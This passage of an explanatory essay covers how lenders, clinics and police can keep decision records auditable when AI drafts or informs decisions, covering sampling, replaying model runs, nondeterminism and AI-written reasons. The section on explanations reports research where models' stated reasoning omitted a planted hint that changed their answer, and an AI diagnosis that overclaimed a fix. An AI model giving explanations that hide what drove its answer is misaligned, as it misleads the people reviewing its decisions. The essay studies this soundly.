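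It is better to work out the required sample size in advance. The table shows how many cases the lender needs per quarter for an 80% chance of detecting a rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Cases needed per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,091 |

If two readers each spend 20 minutes on a file, 60 cases take 40 hours and 197 take about 131. A lender of this size could probably manage 197 cases a quarter. That would be enough to detect a doubling from 10%, but usually not smaller changes. To detect those, it has to watch the trend over several quarters or rely on automatic indicators, such as the share of repeated text.

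The cases also have to be the same age. If the readers get three-month-old files in March and fourteen-month-old files in June, more of the June files will fail because some logs will have reached their deletion date. That is a real problem, but it doesn't mean underwriters have started writing worse notes.

### Correcting for readers who make mistakes

A larger sample doesn't correct for readers who misjudge the files. Planted files with known gaps show how often readers pass a useless file. The lender can also add files known to be sound to see how often readers fail them.

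Suppose readers fail 80% of the bad files and also 5% of the good ones. If 12% of all files are really bad, the readers will fail 0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 5% = 14%. Solving this equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarms) ÷ (share of bad files caught − false alarms)

Here that is (14% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 12%. With these readers, the observed rate is too high when fewer than 20% of files are bad and too low when more than 20% are. If half of the readers' verdicts are failures, the true rate is 60%.

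*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Its interval also accounts for uncertainty in the graders' error rates. Suppose the lender's readers fail 42 of 300 random files (14%). Without the correction, the interval is about 10% to 18%. If the lender estimated the readers' error rates from 40 known good and 40 known bad files, the corrected interval runs from 0% to 21%. With 200 good files instead of 40, it narrows to between 6% and 19%. Known good files help most here because most of the lender's files are good, so even a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many of them.

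The correction works badly when readers are poor at telling good files from bad. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends first checking the denominator, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect readers and 0 for readers who fail good and bad files equally often. It is 0.75 for the lender's readers, but was only 0.27 for the people who looked for altered records in *Hearsay*. At 0.27, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes almost four points in the corrected rate, so the corrected rate can be further from the truth than the observed one.

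Comparisons over time are even less reliable, because the readers' error rates can change. Suppose the share of bad files rises from 20% in March to 30% in September, but readers catch only 40% of them in September, down from 80%, because underwriters have learned to write more plausible stock phrases. If readers also wrongly fail 5% of good files in both months, they fail 20% of all files in March and 15.5% in September. Correcting both results with the March error rates gives 20% and 14%, so the lender reports an improvement although its records have got much worse.

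Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. When language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions, the correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence because it used the same error rates for both. The lender therefore has to include new files of known quality in every test. The gaps in these files should resemble those that currently occur, since readers may easily spot a deleted note yet miss one that is fluent but empty.

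### A few hundred cases among millions

Matthew Arthurs, who has managed large operations in insurance technology, objects to audits like these in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*. He describes an insurer whose AI system goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to making 5,000. The insurer has too few reviewers, so the share they check falls from 10% to 5%. It can still point to a documented review process, even though no person looks at the great majority of decisions.

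The insurer's sample now gives a more precise measurement, because the insurer reviews 250 cases a week instead of 100, and precision depends on that number and hardly at all on the percentage reviewed. But the insurer also leaves 4,750 decisions a week unchecked, up from 900. If 10% of unchecked decisions are faulty, the number of faulty decisions that nobody checks has risen from 90 to 475 a week. Arthurs accepts sampling but rightly objects that organisations confuse it with a system for governing decisions. The lender can learn from a sample that its records are failing, but somebody still has to repair the process.

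For common failures, a small random sample is precise enough to show that something is wrong, even when the total number of decisions is very large. If 60 of 300 random files fail, the true failure rate is probably between 16% and 25%, whether the lender made 10,000 decisions or 10 million.

Small random samples usually miss rare failures. If one file in 10,000 is unusable, 10 million decisions include 1,000 unusable ones, and each may belong to someone who can't get an explanation for a refused loan. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the lender would need to draw nearly 30,000 cases, which would take two readers about 20,000 hours in total.

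To find rare failures, the lender should use software to check every file for missing fields and broken links, and have people read the suspicious ones. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proposes a more systematic search for groups of cases in which an AI system performs badly. The auditor uses the results so far to decide which cases to examine next, and the statistical method accounts for this. The lender could search its files similarly, for instance by drawing more cases from a branch where two files have already failed. It should keep those results separate from its random sample, because including them would make the overall failure rate look too high.

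## Re-running the model and relying on reasons written by AI

When a lender's files lack reasons for its decisions, two substitutes are tempting because they take underwriters almost no time. The lender can store the model's inputs and rerun the model when somebody complains, or it can have a language model write the reasons and the underwriter sign them.

### What the lender must store to repeat a run

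In the case of the misread employment contract, a language model wrote in March that the applicant's job would end in June. The underwriter declined the loan, and the applicant complained fourteen months later. The reviewer needs much more than the contract to repeat the March run.

| Item | What to store | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version | The general name now leads to a newer model |
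| Prompt | The full text of the instructions | Somebody has reworded them since |
| Documents | The copies the model received | The applicant has uploaded a newer contract |
| Settings | The values the software really sent | The log shows a value the software never sent |
| Tool results | Every answer from other software, including errors | The credit bureau now returns different data |
| Time and order | Clock readings, random choices, the sequence of steps | An agent works out the applicant's age from today's date |

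A log can record a setting that was never sent to the model. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) meant to run Anthropic's Claude models with the randomness setting at zero. His logs recorded a zero, but the requests omitted the setting, so the models ran on the vendor's default.

Some of the items may be stored on a vendor's servers. OpenAI, for example, let customers save prompts on its servers and call them by a reference, but it scheduled that service to close on 30 November 2026. A lender that logged only the reference would need to copy the prompt text before then.

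Tool results matter most for AI agents, which may query several other programs before they answer. In a live rerun, the agent queries the credit bureau again and gets today's answer, while in a controlled replay it gets the stored one. Khatchadourian points out that a list of stored answers isn't enough if the agent makes a new query the second time. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes his own recorder for agents, which ends the replay with an error when this happens. At its lower recording levels, it keeps only hashes of some tool results, so it can't replay those.

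### Why the same input can give a different output

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random, favouring the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token.

Some vendors no longer let users try to get repeatable output by setting the temperature to zero. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the setting as removed from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026.

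Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the open model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", with more differences later in the text.

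The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, rounding loses the 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The contract summary may therefore have depended on how busy the vendor's server was that morning, which the lender cannot record.

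Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with software that always adds numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. The fix slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for a similar fix. A lender can use such software only if it runs the model itself, and it must also keep the same hardware and software versions.

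Vendors also change models without renaming them. According to OpenAI, it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images. If the lender had sent a scanned contract to one of them on 23 September, the model could have misread it, and a second run in October might not have repeated the error. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI's "system fingerprint" can reveal such a change but can't restore the old configuration. The paper recommends archiving the raw outputs.

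Eventually the vendor switches the model off. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after the date in the model's name, and requests to it now fail. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December, sixteen months after the date in its name. In the parental-leave case, the borrower stopped paying after eighteen months. By then, even a lender that had used either model from its first day couldn't have replayed the decision through the standard service.

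A lender may still be able to run a model after it is retired. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that define each model, and hopes to make old models available again. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access after a shutdown. A lender that uses an open model can keep its own copy.

### How often repeated runs agree

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated the same prompts at temperature zero, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct, compared with about 9% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are old. Matching exact wording is also a strict standard, because two summaries can use different words and both get the end date right. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents' text matched exactly in under 5% of cases even when their behaviour was otherwise consistent.

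The lender cares more about whether the decision stays the same. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, hosted models from Google and Anthropic each assessed 44 or 50 invented compliance alerts three times. All three runs gave the same decision in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. These rates may be too high, because the test software filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't read the model's.

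In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran a cleaner test in July 2026 with two newer models and 100 invented finance cases, again running each case three times. For each case, he calculated the share of runs that matched the most common result.

| What he compared | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools used | 69.4% | 66.9% |
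| Tools, their inputs and their results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These percentages look much better than the earlier ones partly because the measure is more lenient. Two matching runs out of three count as 67% here but counted as a failure before. Converting to the stricter measure, we can estimate that the new models were unanimous in somewhere between 83% and 93% of cases.

The path to a decision varied far more than the decision itself. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same tools in the same order three times and always decided to escalate. Its search for earlier fixes found nothing in the first run, but in the other two it worded the search differently and found an entry summarising 50 similar cases. A reviewer who had only one of the later runs would think the first decision was based on precedents that the model had not found.

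Scores on longer tasks vary too. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven times on the same 18 financial research questions. The agent met between 105 and 123 of the 149 criteria in each run. Between one run and the next, 15 to 28 criteria switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

All of these agents took several steps, and differences can build up from one step to the next. A model that only summarises a contract may well produce more consistent output when re-run, but the lender would have to measure that on its own documents.

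### When the replay and the record disagree

Business software often stores a list of events and rebuilds everything else from it. A bank, for example, can recalculate a balance from the list of payments and always get the same number. This stops working when one of the steps is a language model. Solozobov cites a May 2026 preprint by Srinivasan that uses the term "Replay Divergence Problem" for the way programs can produce different results from the same unaltered log after the model or prompt changes.

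Suppose the lender saves storage by keeping the contract and the prompt but not the summary, and the software rewrites the summary whenever someone opens the file. In March, the summary read "job ends in June". When the reviewer opens the file fourteen months later, the new summary reads "permanent position after a probation period". From the file, the underwriter now appears to have turned down a permanent employee for no reason.

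If a model's output was stored, software can replay the run without calling the model again. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, separates seven claims that people make when they say they can replay a run. They may mean, for example, that the stored bytes are unchanged, that the model reaches the same decision again, or that the software can repeat its steps using answers read from the log. The system Nakajima examines, described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026), relies on stored answers in this last way. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes calling the model again as "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

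Nakajima checked 5,540 public logs at every point where somebody might want to restart a run, a total of 317,296 points. At 11% of them, the log had been cut between a request to the model and its answer, so the run couldn't safely continue. At another 38%, the run could continue only if the software used the recorded answer. Replay also can't undo what the first run did. If an agent sent the applicant a rejection letter, the applicant has still received it even if a new run leaves the letter out, and a carelessly set up run may send it twice.

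Repeating the run is especially unreliable for investigating a rare error. Suppose the model misreads this contract in one run out of ten and March was one of those runs. A single replay has a 90% chance of producing a correct summary, in which case the reviewer would probably blame the underwriter. Even with ten replays, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that every summary is correct. The reviewer would need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the error again. If the March summary had been saved in the file, the reviewer could check it for the error without replaying anything.

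Even perfect agreement between runs does not show that the records are complete. Khatchadourian recorded 48 runs in which the agents repeated every step exactly, then deleted the first tool call from every record. The records still agreed perfectly because they all had the same gap. Checking each record for the tools its task required revealed the gap in only half of them. To find it in all 48, he had to compare the records with a second log that another part of the software wrote as each call finished.

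### What a replay can show

The lender's scoring model gives the same output for the same input, so the lender can check the log by re-running the model. If the model returns 24% for the stored application but the log says 31%, somebody has changed the data or the model, or the log was wrong from the start.

Replay is also useful for testing a changed rule. Solozobov describes two commercial products, from Styra and Permit.io, that take past decisions about who may access a system and run them again under different rules. The lender can do this in a spreadsheet by applying a cut-off of 30% instead of 25% to the stored scores of last month's 10,000 applications and counting how many recommendations change. The parental-leave applicant, at 31%, would still get a recommendation to decline.

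The result covers only the recommendations, because no stored input can reproduce the underwriter's part of the decision. She might have approved some of the applicants between 25% and 30% anyway, and she might have declined others despite the new advice.

When a language model is involved, a test like this needs a comparison group. *The Replay Gap* (2026) restarted recorded agent runs partway through by repeating the recorded actions, which rebuilt the original situation exactly in 707 of 708 attempts. Either the same model or a different one then continued the run. The different model diverged further from the original run in every comparison, but the same model also diverged, so only the difference between the two can be attributed to changing the model.

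Suppose the lender rewords its prompt, runs 500 old contracts through the model again, and gets a different end date in 60 of the summaries. If 45 also change when the lender reruns the old prompt, the new wording probably accounts for only about 15. Galeone and colleagues found that an automatic tool for improving their agent had accepted a change because it raised the score by seven criteria. Two runs with nothing changed between them had also differed by seven.

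### Explanations that come with the answer

Many AI systems can write an explanation of their recommendation. If the lender's model recommends a decline and adds "the applicant's contract ends in June", the file seems to contain a reason, but this stated reason may not be what produced the recommendation.

Researchers can test an AI's explanation of its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted answer, the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%. Explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned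 it, so a long explanation is not evidence of honesty.

Those models are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. Nobody can repeat the Claude half of the experiment through the ordinary service, because Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026. The lender could still use the method by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's first name, and checking whether the recommendation changes while the stated reason stays the same.

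*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) argues that an explanation should record reasoning as it happens, not summarise it afterwards. It proposes a system that saves a separate output for each step, such as finding evidence or checking a rule, which would help a reviewer see where a case went wrong. Recording each step doesn't remove the problem that Chen and colleagues found, because their models wrote the incomplete reasoning before answering.

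Explanations that an AI system writes afterwards can be partly right. Galeone and colleagues had one language model diagnose 20 failed runs of their finance agent, and had four other models read the same runs without seeing its diagnosis. The four models identified the same fault as the first in 75 of 80 comparisons, but their location for the fault was within five steps of the first model's in only 45.

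The first model also claimed too much. In one case it wrote that correcting a single choice would have fixed every later figure, but a parallel run had made the corrected choice and still failed all eight checks. Someone reading only the explanation would have had no reason to doubt it. Repeated runs were useful here because they tested a causal claim that the record of one run couldn't settle.

### Clinical notes that a doctor only signs

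"Ambient documentation" software listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note, which the doctor checks and signs. UTHealth Houston's *Trust, But Verify!*, a guide for auditors, gives the example of a routine follow-up visit. The draft recorded a regular heart rhythm and no swelling in the legs, but nobody had examined the patient's heart or mentioned doing so. In another example, the note described shortness of breath that had worsened over two weeks, but later described the symptoms as improving.

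A made-up examination looks like a real one in the file. It can support a higher bill, and the next doctor may rely on it. The guide therefore tells auditors to look for findings that nobody discussed, notes much longer than the doctor used to write, and doctors who sign notes without editing them. Its examples are teaching cases, and it gives no count of how often such errors occur.

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47%. They classed 44% of the inventions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the content the doctors checked for.

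At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, a note of 20 sentences would contain at least one invention 26% of the time if errors were independent (1 − 0.9853²⁰). Errors probably cluster in difficult conversations, so the true share of affected notes would be lower. The 1.47% rate averages many versions of the software, some much worse than others, and better models have come out since.

An auditor needs the recording or a transcript to check a note against the visit. If the clinic deletes both after the doctor signs, the auditor can still find contradictions within the note, but can't tell if it describes an examination that never happened. If the clinic keeps only the signed version, nobody can tell whether the doctor corrected errors in the AI's draft or signed it without reading it.

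### Police reports and California's rule on drafts

Axon, which makes body cameras for police, sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. The officer fills in placeholders, edits the text and signs the report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that the program didn't keep its original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create more disclosure work for police and prosecutors.

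That makes it very hard to question a report in court. Suppose it says that the driver reached for his waistband, but the audio contains nothing of the kind. The officer may have seen it and added the sentence, which would make it eyewitness testimony, or the program may have invented it and the officer signed the report without noticing. Only the draft can show which happened. Without drafts, outsiders also can't measure the program's error rate, and figures comparable to those for medical notes are hard to find.

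California's Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep a record of who used the AI program and which audio or video it worked from. The report must name the program and say that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that the facts are true.

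The law goes further on this point than the logging duty in the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require anyone to keep a record of a person's reasons. With the draft, the final report and the recording, a defence lawyer can find every sentence the officer added, removed or left alone. But the officer may have checked an unchanged sentence carefully or never read it, and the law doesn't require him to explain the changes he did make.

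### A full field with less evidence in it

Suppose the lender's language model drafts a reason for every decision. For the parental-leave loan it writes "low average due to parental leave, letter confirms full salary", and the underwriter clicks to accept it. She would have written the same words herself, but the model would also have written them if she had approved the loan because the applicant had repaid an earlier loan on time, or if she had never opened the letter.

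The file would pass almost every check. The reason field is filled in, the text is specific to the case, and the time stamp is right. In a reconstruction test, two outside readers would both find the reason and the letter that supports it, and both would mark the answer as established.

A note in the underwriter's own words is evidence because it is hard to write without reading the documents. Suppose half of all overrides are careful and half careless, and that underwriters write a specific reason in 90% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones. A reviewer who finds a specific reason can then be 90% sure that the decision was careful:

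0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the software writes a specific reason every time, the reviewer is back at 50% and learns less from the notes, even though they have improved on average.

### The case for letting AI write

Without an AI draft, people often write a bad note or none. At the hospitals in Riyadh, about one override in a thousand had a readable typed explanation. The underwriter with 120 cases a day had about 13 seconds for the note on an acceptance, enough time to type about nine words or read more than fifty. A draft could list the documents, the score, the cut-off and the reasons against the decision, most of which she would not have written herself.

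People's own notes also contain errors and omissions. Asgari and colleagues report that improving their prompts and process brought the rate of major errors below the rates other researchers had published for notes written by people. Several of them worked for Tortus, a company that sells AI note-writing software, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

AI drafting tools have saved less time than one might expect. In a 2025 randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, one of two tools cut the time spent on each note by about a tenth, while the other made no clear difference. In a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, Draft One didn't help police officers write reports faster. Checking a draft properly takes time, so people who save a lot of time may be skipping the check.

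The argument for AI drafts is strongest when the note describes something that can be checked against another record. A recording can show whether the doctor examined the patient's heart, and the loan system can show whether the underwriter opened the letter. But no recording shows why she approved the loan, so an AI draft of her reason is a guess until she corrects it, and her click to accept the draft doesn't show whether she tried to correct it.

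## Keeping records usable when the workload rises

The underwriter has to give her reason herself, since neither a replay nor an AI draft can supply it. At 120 cases a day, she has about 60 minutes left after reading the applications, and she needs most of that time to decide. The lender will probably have to make recording quicker and also give her fewer cases.

### What software can record for her

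Except for the underwriter's reason, software can record everything in the audit trail, including the screen she saw, without taking any of her time. Each month, 10,000 saved screens at 200 kilobytes each add only 2 gigabytes of storage. Even a system like Shaw's, which writes every record before it releases the decision, causes no delay that an underwriter would notice.

The software should record times too. A nurse interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* described emptying a patient's catheter bag at 11 pm but entering the time as 9.59 pm, because the system closed the day at 10 pm and the form had no place for the true time.

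### Asking while the case is still open

The best time to ask an underwriter for the reason is after they have chosen and before the decision becomes final. Smith, who argues for written bail rulings, warns that reasons judges write later may be little more than justifications for what they had already decided. Dauphin County, Pennsylvania, requires judges to give written reasons when they set bail.

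The pilot trial *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* tested such prompts on doctors. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for certain respiratory infections, the software showed a summary of the guidelines and a box for a reason. It also displayed a notice that colleagues could read the reason in the patient's record. If the doctor left the box empty, the record would instead show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".

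A default sentence like this would suit the lender, because a hurried underwriter wouldn't even have to pick "no reason recorded" from a menu.

The prompts don't guarantee useful reasons, though. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (Brown, Zelch and colleagues, 2022) covers 560 reasons from three pilot projects of this kind in Chicago. Doctors typed something in 64% of cases and otherwise left the default sentence. The average reason had 29 characters. Three physicians reviewed the reasons and couldn't tell whether 65% of them described an appropriate decision.

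### Prompts also change what people decide

A larger antibiotic trial ran for 18 months at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. At practices where doctors had to justify their prescriptions, the share of visits with an inappropriate antibiotic fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. At practices with none of the tested measures, it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the prompt to justify probably accounts for about seven percentage points of the drop.

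Other trials are harder to interpret. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, compared 30 practices that received alerts and a short course with 30 that received only the course. The alerts required doctors to justify two kinds of test in older patients. Prostate tests fell by 8.7 per 100 patients a year relative to the other practices, and urine tests without a specific reason fell by 5.5. But the alerts also described the tests' harms and told doctors what most of their colleagues did, so the separate effect of having to write a reason remains unknown.

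Some of the drop in urine tests may also come from better paperwork. Persell and colleagues counted a urine test as unspecific if the record contained no code for a relevant symptom, so a doctor who ordered the same test but added the code would lower the count.

*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) found no clear effect among 22,616 patients with acute pain. The odds of an opioid prescription were 26% lower where doctors had to write a reason, but the confidence interval ran from 54% lower to 18% higher. Only 3.1% of patients received an opioid, while the researchers had planned for about 20%, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had also left out the default sentence for when a doctor left the reason blank, at the request of the groups that governed the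 hospitals' software.

All of these researchers attached the prompt to something they wanted doctors to do less often. The lender would attach it to overrides, which are needed whenever the model is wrong. If the prompt works as it did with antibiotics, underwriters will override the model less often, including in some cases where an override is justified.

In a trial in Philadelphia, a software alert made it very hard for doctors to prescribe a pair of drugs that interact badly. Doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% of the usual ones. The hospital's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, although none came to harm, according to Penn Medicine.

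If a prompt reduced the lender's overrides from 800 to 600 a month, the lender wouldn't know whether the 200 lost overrides would have been mistakes or corrections. To find out, it could first give the new form to a random half of its underwriters, then have a colleague who can't see the score decide a sample of cases from both halves.

All this evidence comes from medicine, and most of the alerts followed fixed rules. A planned trial with 800 patients is closer to current AI because it will use a machine-learning model to flag patients at risk of an opioid overdose. In one of its three groups, doctors will also receive prompts to justify their prescriptions. The trial's main outcome is safer prescribing, so it probably won't show whether the written reasons are useful to a later reader.

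### A short code and one sentence

Choosing from a menu is faster than typing, and the answers are easier to count, but the record's usefulness depends on the options offered. At the Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, even a doctor who chose carefully between options such as "Physician Clinical Judgement" and "Physician Addressed" would have recorded nothing about the patient.

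Better menus seem to help. In a small usability study, prescribers gave more clinically appropriate reasons when they picked from a list than when they typed, though this partly shows that people can recognise a good reason someone else has written. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2025) has worked on standard terms for overrides, which would make counts comparable between hospitals.

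Two American courts disagreed about whether ticked boxes are enough to record the reasons for a decision. Judges in Cullman County, Alabama, set bail on a form that lists fourteen factors and "Other". According to Smith, the trial court found the form inadequate because a tick beside "the defendant's reputation, character, and health" doesn't show whether these counted for or against him. The appeals court accepted the form, reasoning that most of the factors are either present or absent. The trial court had the better argument for anyone who has to reconstruct a decision, since the code "employment" in a loan file could mean that the applicant's job is secure or that it ends in June.

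The lender should therefore ask for a code and one sentence. The question above the box should be "Which fact in this case made you depart from the score?", which is harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Reason?", where an underwriter can just type "see file". In the pilot projects, "benefits outweigh risk" would have fitted almost any prescription, whereas "Cannot use nsaids b/c of renal disease" explains why this patient couldn't take ordinary painkillers. The underwriter could then link the reason to its evidence, without more typing, by clicking on the document that shows the fact.

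### Reasons for some of the acceptances

Choosing a code, typing ten words and clicking on a document might take 40 seconds. The lender's four underwriters work about 21 days a month.

| Cases that need a reason | Notes a month | Hours a month | Minutes a day per underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 overrides | 800 | 9 | 6 |
| Overrides and a random 5% of the 9,200 acceptances | 1,260 | 14 | 10 |
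| All decisions | 10,000 | 111 | 79 |

Writing reasons for every decision would take longer than the 60 minutes each underwriter has left after reading. The random 5% sample adds 460 notes and about five hours of work a month, which is a small amount of time for finding out whether underwriters have any reasons when they agree with the model.

The software should choose whether to ask the underwriter for a reason only after she has clicked "accept". If she knew in advance, she would read that application more carefully than the rest. She would get five or six of these requests a day. If she can't think of a reason, she should be free to change her mind, and the log should still keep her first choice.

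Under this plan, the reviewer still saves time by agreeing with the model. Every override takes 40 seconds of writing, while an acceptance takes 2 seconds on average because only 5% of acceptances require a written reason. The lender can't remove that difference without asking for reasons in every case, but it can track whether overrides become rarer.

The other weakness is that an applicant whom the underwriter turned down on the model's advice has only a 5% chance of finding the reason in her file. Suppose 2,000 of the accepted recommendations are refusals. Asking underwriters for a reason for each of these, for every override and for 5% of the other accepted recommendations would take 35 hours a month, or 25 minutes a day per underwriter. The 14-hour plan is enough to monitor the underwriters, but a lender that wants to answer complaints should allow the extra 21 hours.

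### A limit on cases per person

Suppose the lender decides that an underwriter needs at least a minute to think about each application after three minutes of reading. She can then review 105 cases in her 420 minutes. Writing notes under the 14-hour plan adds an average of 5 seconds per case, which lowers the limit to about 103. Of the total reduction from 120 cases a day, 15 are due to the thinking time and about two to the notes.

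If each underwriter is limited to 103 cases, four can't handle 10,000 applications a month, so the lender needs a fifth. Hiring one is the most expensive remedy, and the argument for it rests on arithmetic rather than on a trial of caseload limits.

Bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, are an example of very short reviews. Up to 45 people in a row had video hearings of one or two minutes each, and officers usually set bail from a fixed schedule. Judges reviewed the amounts on the next business day and changed them in fewer than 1% of misdemeanour cases. Lack of time may not have been the only reason they changed so few.

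After Illinois abolished cash bail and required written reasons for some decisions, the median hearing length in the courts that researchers observed rose from between four and six minutes to between ten and thirty. Smith attributes part of the increase to judges who wanted to leave an adequate record for an appeal.

A lender that won't pay for a fifth underwriter could let the model approve the simplest applications alone and label them as automated decisions. Other legal duties may then apply, but those files would no longer contain human reviews that lasted only a few seconds.

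### When the record fails

Software should not finalise a loan if it can't store the score or the model version. But blocking a decision until someone enters their reasons works badly. A physician in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* said that when a screen won't let him prescribe until he enters new data, "you are just going to make it up". TechTarget, reporting on a review of such compulsory steps, describes a clinic that required doctors to record the aim of each chemotherapy treatment. Documentation didn't increase, and doctors avoided the template.

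Smith's proposal for bail makes the decision itself depend on written reasons, rather than just requiring a text box to be filled in. Judges would have 48 hours from the arrest to issue written reasons, and the defendant would go free automatically if they missed the deadline. The lender could similarly send every refusal without a usable reason to a second underwriter, who would decide the next morning without seeing the first answer. The applicant would get a fresh decision without having to complain, and the first underwriter's manager could see how often this happens.

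The lender can also slow down before the files become useless. If more than 20% of the reasons recorded in a week are unusable, for instance, the manager could lower the daily number of cases until that share falls. Applicants would wait longer, which is tolerable for most personal loans. In a hospital, staff would need to be able to override any such limit in an emergency, with each override recorded.

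### Somebody who reads the notes

One named person should read the notes and be responsible for the gaps, with the authority to order repairs in other departments' systems. Reading all 1,260 notes at 10 seconds each would take three and a half hours a month.

Reading the comments can be worth the effort. In *Cranky comments*, researchers read what doctors had typed when they overrode warnings and found faults in 26% of the active rules in their system, which they consider a minimum. Searching for a list of words that express irritation was enough to find many of the useful comments, so even a small organisation could do it. If several of the lender's underwriters mention parental leave, the credit department can change how it calculates average income and tell them that their notes led to the change.

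Regular feedback may help too, though the evidence is mixed. Kraemer and colleagues also tested monthly emails that compared each doctor's opioid prescriptions with those of colleagues. The odds of a prescription were 40% lower in that group, but they had been 40% lower before the emails began, so the gap may reflect existing differences between the practices. The review *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* found more consistent effects in trials that combined accountability with feedback. None of this shows that emails about the quality of notes would improve the notes.

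The owner should repeat the reconstruction test a year after a successful repair, because improvements can fade. Twelve months after the antibiotic prompts ended, inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2%, according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*. At the comparison practices it had fallen from 14% to 12%, so most of the advantage was gone. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that in the trial by Persell and colleagues, the drop in urine tests lasted for a year after the alerts stopped, but the drop in prostate tests didn't.

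### Time taken from the decision

The most practical objection to written reasons is that writing them takes an underwriter's attention away from the next case. A federal appeals court took this view when it struck down an order for written reasons in Harris County. It refused to demand 50,000 written opinions a year, said the burden would "do more harm than good", and required the officers only to state their reasons aloud.

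The burden depends on what counts as a reason. 50,000 notes take 556 hours a year at 40 seconds each, about a third of one employee's working time, and more than 8,000 hours at ten minutes each.

Smith goes further, arguing that if courts can't explain their decisions without collapsing, they are handling too many cases, and that requiring written reasons would push them to detain fewer people or prosecutors to bring fewer charges. This argument is convincing where the alternative is jailing somebody without a stated reason, but weaker for a lender, which could respond to the extra work by overriding less often.

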